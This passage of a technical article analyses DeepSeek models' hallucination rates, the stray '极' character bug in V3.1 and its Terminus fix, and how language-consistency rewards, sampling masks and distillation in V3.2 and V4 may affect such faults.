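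The distinction matters in practice because models often answer when they should decline. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking DeepSeek's V3 for a person's birthday and telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. If V3 had declined all three times, its share of correct answers would still have been zero, but it would have served a user much better.

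A model that attempts more questions can also raise both its SimpleQA score and its number of false statements, just as one that attempts fewer can lower both. *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?* describes the first pattern in OpenAI's models. They attempted more questions than before, but the additional answers were more likely to be wrong than right, so hallucinations increased faster than accuracy.

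DeepSeek may have trained R1-0528 to be more cautious about using its own knowledge, which could explain both its better summaries and its lower SimpleQA score. A more cautious model might leave out "South Korean" when the source doesn't mention it, and also decline some factual questions that R1 would have guessed correctly. The shares of refusals and wrong answers on SimpleQA would help to test this, and DeepSeek presumably has them, since the benchmark's grading produces them.

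*A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*, from the University of Hong Kong's business school, separates factual hallucinations from failures to stay faithful to the user's instructions or text. It found that current models generally controlled the second kind well and had more trouble with the first. Reasoning models such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, in their thinking modes, did better than general-purpose models, while the DeepSeek series was relatively weak. This suggests that DeepSeek's models still did worse than their competitors, but because the result covers the whole series, it can't show whether R1-0528 improved on R1.

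## V3.1, Terminus and after: whether the faults came back

V3.1 replaced both R1-0528 and V3-0324 in August 2025, and users soon reported mixed Chinese and English in its output. They also reported that the character 极 ("extreme") appeared in English text and code where it made no sense. A month later DeepSeek released Terminus to reduce both problems.

V3.1 hallucinated less than R1-0528 when summarizing, but V4 rarely declines to answer factual questions that it can't answer correctly.

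### The stray character in V3.1

In *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, a post on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, a user complains that 极 often appeared in file paths when V3.1 edited code. The user had given it the ordinary task of adding a function to an existing file. One wrong character in a path is enough to stop a program from finding the file. DataFunTalk's *DeepSeek‑V3.1‑Terminus Fixes the ‘Extreme’ Bug and Outperforms Gemini 2.5 Pro* gives another example where `time.Second`, a unit of time in a program, became `time.Se极`.

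A V3.1 user opened a discussion on Hugging Face, where DeepSeek publishes its weights, to ask whether others had noticed the character. The discussion received six "plus" reactions. Another discussion there is about garbled output when the model makes complicated calls to other software.

Nobody has published a rate for the fault, and "often" is one user's impression. But even a very rare fault would be noticeable in programming, because a model working as an agent writes a lot of text. If one token in 100,000 came out as a stray character, a 50,000-token session would have about a 39% chance of containing at least one.

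Stray characters and mixed languages look like different faults, though DeepSeek treats them as one issue. A bilingual reader can still understand a Chinese sentence that contains an English term, but `time.Se极` has no meaning in either language because 极 has replaced the end of a word.

V3.1 may not have been the first model to do this. In *Glitch Token Issue in DeepSeek-R1-0528-AWQ*, alexchenyu describes the same character in a compressed copy of R1-0528. It occasionally appeared in English output after English prompts that exceeded about 50,000 tokens and contained code or formatted text. So the fault may go back at least to May 2025, although compression could have caused it or made it more frequent in that copy.

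### Possible causes

alexchenyu suspected that compression had put the model out of step with its tokenizer, the component that converts between text and tokens. This is a guess, and it would not explain the fault in an uncompressed model. DeepSeek responded to the complaints about V3.1 by changing the weights, which suggests that it located at least part of the problem in the model itself.

Reinforcement learning could also have contributed. GRPO credits every token in a successful answer, so it would also reinforce a stray character in the reasoning or in a comment. This explains stray characters in file paths less well, since a wrong path usually makes the task fail. DeepSeek has not published a cause.

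The language-consistency reward would have done little to prevent V3.1's stray characters, even if DeepSeek used it for that model. In the form DeepSeek described for R1, the reward covers only the chain of thought, but users found the characters in answers and files. The fault therefore also affected people who only wanted working code and never read the reasoning, while R1-Zero's language mixing was mainly a problem for those who did read it.

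### What Terminus changed

In the English model card for Terminus, DeepSeek describes the change as "reducing instances of mixed Chinese-English text and occasional abnormal characters". DeepSeek is equally cautious in the Chinese announcement, where it uses a verb that means "eased" or "alleviated" and describes the output as more stable. Neither document gives a rate for these faults before or after the update, or explains how DeepSeek made the change.

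The card does compare the two models on 12 benchmarks, including these:

| Test | V3.1 | Terminus |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions from many fields) | 15.9 | 21.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | 74.8 | 74.9 |
| Codeforces (competition programming, rating) | 2091 | 2046 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (repairing real software) | 54.5 | 57.8 |
| Terminal-bench (working through a command line) | 31.3 | 36.7 |
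| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 30.0 | 38.5 |
| BrowseComp-zh (the same in Chinese) | 49.2 | 45.0 |

None of these tests measures language consistency, but the programming results are indirect evidence, because a stray character normally makes a program fail. If the fault had spoiled 5% of the programs that V3.1 would otherwise have got right on LiveCodeBench, fixing it completely would have raised the score by almost four points. The score rose by 0.1 points, so the fault was probably rare in short competition programs, unless Terminus failed to fix it there or got worse in some other way.

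SWE-bench Multilingual and Terminal-bench involve longer tasks with many files and commands, so a rare error has more chances to do damage. Terminus scored higher than V3.1 on both. Fewer stray characters may have helped, but DeepSeek also worked on the model's performance as a coding agent in the same update, and the scores don't show how much each change contributed.

Keeping the languages apart may have contributed to the drop on BrowseComp-zh, since the model got worse at searching in Chinese while it got better in English. But DeepSeek also changed the search agent's prompt template and tools between the two versions. V3.2 later scored 65.0 on the Chinese test after training that included a language-consistency reward, so a model trained with such a reward can still search well in Chinese.

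### Whether Terminus cured the fault

The only check with a described result used a very small sample. DataFunTalk reports that Terminus wrote five correct versions of a timer program without the stray character. If each program had a 10% chance of containing it, all five would still be clean 59% of the time. A tester would need about 300 clean responses to be 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than 1% of responses. The Cursor user, who was asking Cursor to add the new model, also wrote that Terminus fixed the bug but did not describe a test.

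A better test would use the conditions in which users found the fault. It would run V3.1 and Terminus on the same long coding tasks, with the same host and sampling settings, and use a program to count unexpected Chinese characters in the files and answers. Outsiders could still run it because both sets of weights are public. The two models share a base, so a clear difference in the count would show the effect of the new post-training.

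### The language reward in V3.2

DeepSeek was still using a language-consistency reward at the end of 2025. The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists it for reasoning and agent tasks, along with a reward for correct results and a length penalty. The length penalty could also close a loophole in R1's version of the language reward, which let a model reduce its proportion of foreign words by writing more.

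For general tasks, DeepSeek used a model to score responses against criteria written for each prompt. The criteria could include staying in the user's language, but the report does not mention a separate language reward for these tasks.

Terminus may have had the same reward. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, Terminus and V3.2-Exp used the same post-training strategy, and V3.2 kept V3.2-Exp's pipeline. It is unclear whether the original V3.1 also had the reward, so adding it may or may not explain the improvement DeepSeek claimed for Terminus.

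The reward probably had less influence in V3.2 than in R1 on questions the model could already solve. R1's version of GRPO divided by the standard deviation, which magnified tiny differences in language. The formula in the V3.2 report leaves out that division:

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)

Suppose all 16 answers to a question are correct. Fifteen have reasoning entirely in English, and one has a single Chinese character among 5,000 words. If the language reward has the same weight as in R1, that answer scores 1.9998 and the others score 2.

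| Method | Advantage of the answer with the stray character |
|---|---|
| R1's formula | −3.87 |
| V3.2's formula | −0.0002 |

V3.2's formula still discourages long passages in the wrong language, because those change the score much more, but it barely discourages an isolated character. R1's formula would have strongly discouraged the character in this example. In practice, though, the answers in a group usually also differ in harmless foreign words, and those differences would outweigh a single stray character.

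### Keeping unlikely tokens out of training

V3.2's training included another measure that may work better against stray characters. DeepSeek generated the model's training answers with top-*p* sampling, which chooses each token from only the most likely ones, up to a set share of the total probability. This keeps unlikely characters out of the answers, so training can't reinforce them when an answer is correct.

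This limit creates a mismatch between the probabilities used in sampling and those used in training. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, and the sampler keeps only the first two, rescaling them to about 63% and 37%. If the training step then calculates the first token's probability over all three, it gets 60%, so the token appears to have become less likely although the model has not changed. GRPO relies on the ratio of the new probability to the old one, so such errors can destabilise training.

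DeepSeek's solution, called Keep Sampling Mask, records which tokens the sampler excluded and excludes them again in the training step. Both probabilities are then 63%, which gives the correct ratio of 1. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, combining the mask with top-*p* sampling "effectively preserves language consistency during RL training".

DeepSeek publishes no measurements for this claim, but it fits the earlier experiments on Ukrainian arithmetic, where a similar limit also worked. That limit reduced accuracy somewhat, but the V3.2 report doesn't mention any such loss.

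The method stops training from making an excluded token more likely, but it doesn't directly train the model to avoid that token. Someone who runs the finished model without a similar limit on sampling may therefore still see it occasionally.

V3.2 had a different reasoning problem. In tests that involved using other software, DeepSeek found that the model often checked its work repeatedly, which could push it past its 128,000-token limit and lower its scores. R1-Zero's "endless repetition" was probably a cruder fault, but both lengthen a chain of thought without making it more useful.

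### V4's new training method

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on V4, does not name a language-consistency reward in its account of post-training. DeepSeek may still have used one, because it first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming by adapting the V3.2 pipeline, which had included the reward.

What did change was the final stage. DeepSeek replaced V3.2's final round of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which one model learns from more than ten specialists. The student model writes its own responses, and for each token training compares its probabilities with those of the relevant specialist. The difference to be reduced is

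*D* = Σᵥ *p*(*v*) × log(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*))

Here *v* runs over every token in the vocabulary, *p* is the student's probability for it and *q* is the specialist's. If the student gives a stray character a probability of 1% and the specialist gives it 0.0001%, that character adds about 0.092 to the sum. If both give it the same probability, it adds nothing.

This could make distillation good at removing stray characters. The language-consistency reward gives one score to a whole chain of thought, whereas distillation corrects the model at the position where a stray character might appear, even if the model didn't write it. But if a specialist teacher mixes languages, the student learns to do the same. DeepSeek doesn't present the method as a fix for language problems, so this benefit is a conjecture.

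*DeepSeek-V4* also reports a survey of 85 of DeepSeek's own developers and researchers who used V4-Pro for programming. Their complaints included trivial mistakes, misread prompts and occasional overthinking. The list does not include stray characters, which suggests that they were no longer common in code, but it is too short to show that they had disappeared.

V4.1-Flash is harder to assess. DeepSeek (2026) promotes the model's capability, speed and cost in its launch announcement, and credits its results to new pre-training methods and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Franzen's (2026) launch report for the technology news site VentureBeat also focuses on price and performance. The increase in reinforcement learning is a reason to test the model for language mixing, because DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter test model drifted out of its target language when trained without the language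 reward.

### Summaries after R1-0528

On Vectara's original leaderboard, V3.1 had a hallucination rate of 5.5%, or about 46 rejected summaries out of 831. Both models it replaced had higher rates (7.7% for R1-0528 and 8.0% for V3-0324), and R1's was far higher, at 14.3%. R1's tendency to add unsupported details therefore did not return in V3.1, at least on short English texts.

It is less certain that V3.1 improved on R1-0528. The same approximation as for R1-0528 puts the ratio of the two rates between about 0.50 and 1.04, so the difference of 18 summaries could be due to chance. The gap of about 14 summaries between V3.1 and the original V3, which had a rate of 3.9%, could also be due to chance.

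Vectara's newer leaderboard uses different documents, so a model's score there can't be compared with a score from the older one. A hallucination rate is an average over the documents in the test, and some kinds of document lead to more errors than others. A model that adds unsupported details to 4% of summaries of short news items and 12% of summaries of long reports would score 4% on a test made up only of news items, but 10% on a test with three quarters reports and one quarter news items. We can tell whether a later release did better only if both releases were tested on the same leaderboard with the same version of the judge.

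DeepSeek's technical reports describe changes in training that could affect how often the models add unsupported details. For V3.2, the company trained the model on 50,275 web search tasks and scored responses on several aspects of quality to improve "both factual reliability and practical helpfulness". This is more than DeepSeek disclosed about R1-0528. However, finding facts on the web is a different task from summarizing a source without adding facts it doesn't contain.

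For V4, DeepSeek had the model judge its own answers against written criteria on tasks that a program can't check, and trained its judging along with its answering. If the model doesn't recognise "South Korean" as an unsupported detail in a summary, it is unlikely to penalise that detail when it judges its own work. This is a real risk because language-model judges missed most of R1's benign additions in Vectara's check. Precise criteria might reduce it.

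DeepSeek's own evaluation of V4-Pro suggests that the habit of adding helpful material may have survived. In a blind comparison with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 professional tasks in Chinese, human judges rated V4-Pro's work better or equal 63% of the time. *DeepSeek-V4* lists among the model's strengths that it anticipates what users want and frequently provides "supplementary insights". It also acknowledges that V4-Pro is less good at condensing long texts into short summaries.

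Vectara had called much the same tendency in R1 "overhelping". Extra insights may be welcome in a business proposal, and the evaluation doesn't show that V4-Pro's additions were unsupported. But a model that tends to add to its material and has trouble condensing it is worth testing carefully on summaries.

### Answers from memory

V4 improved greatly at recalling facts, mainly in its larger version. DeepSeek tested the base models of V3.2 and V4 under the same conditions, and three of the results separate recall from reading:

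| Test | V3.2 base | V4-Flash base | V4-Pro base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (facts from memory) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric (facts from memory) | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| DROP (questions about a supplied passage) | 88.2 | 88.6 | 88.7 |

V4-Pro's base model recalled about twice as many facts as V3.2's, but was hardly any better at answering questions about a passage it was given. Better recall is therefore weak evidence that a model will use a source more faithfully.

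Longer reasoning also helped after post-training. On SimpleQA Verified, V4-Pro answered 45.0% of questions correctly without a chain of thought and 57.9% with its longest reasoning, while V4-Flash rose from 23.1% to 34.1%. V4-Pro's best score was only slightly above its base model's 55.2%, so reasoning may mostly have helped it retrieve facts it had already learned. The comparison is rough because the base model saw 25 example questions first.

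As with R1-0528's SimpleQA score, the share of correct answers doesn't show what a model does when it lacks the answer. AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, measures this directly. Its hallucination rate is

wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

The denominator includes questions that the model declined to answer. A model that always admits when it doesn't know would score 0%, and one that always guesses would score 100%, however many answers it got right. Two invented models, each given 100 questions, show how easily the figure can mislead:

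| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 38 | 2 | 95% |
| B | 20 | 40 | 40 | 50% |

Model A has almost twice model B's hallucination rate but makes slightly fewer false statements, because it answers more questions correctly. Model B is more likely to decline a question it can't answer correctly.

In Artificial Analysis's test, V4-Pro had a hallucination rate of 94% and V4-Flash had 96%. This rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

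V4-Pro still scored 11 points higher than V3.2 on the test's overall index, which adds points for correct answers and subtracts them for wrong ones. A model can raise its score by recalling more facts, even if it is no more likely to decline questions it can't answer correctly. The base models' results suggest that V4-Pro did have much more factual knowledge.

Combining the hallucination rates with DeepSeek's SimpleQA Verified scores gives a rough estimate of how often users would get wrong answers. If the models declined as rarely on those questions as on Artificial Analysis's, V4-Pro with its longest reasoning would answer about 58% correctly and 40% wrongly, and decline between 2% and 3%. V4-Flash would answer about 34% correctly and 63% wrongly. Their hallucination rates are almost the same, but V4-Flash would give over 50% more wrong answers.

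These rates can't show whether R1's habit of adding details to summaries came back, because they come from questions with no source text. An accuracy reward like R1's, which favours guessing, may have led V4 to answer when it should decline, but DeepSeek doesn't report testing this.

The results also no longer apply to the model that many DeepSeek customers receive. Since 14 September 2026, DeepSeek has redirected V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash, and it plans to continue until it releases V4.1-Pro. A developer who chose V4-Pro for its measured error rates would need to test V4.1-Flash separately.
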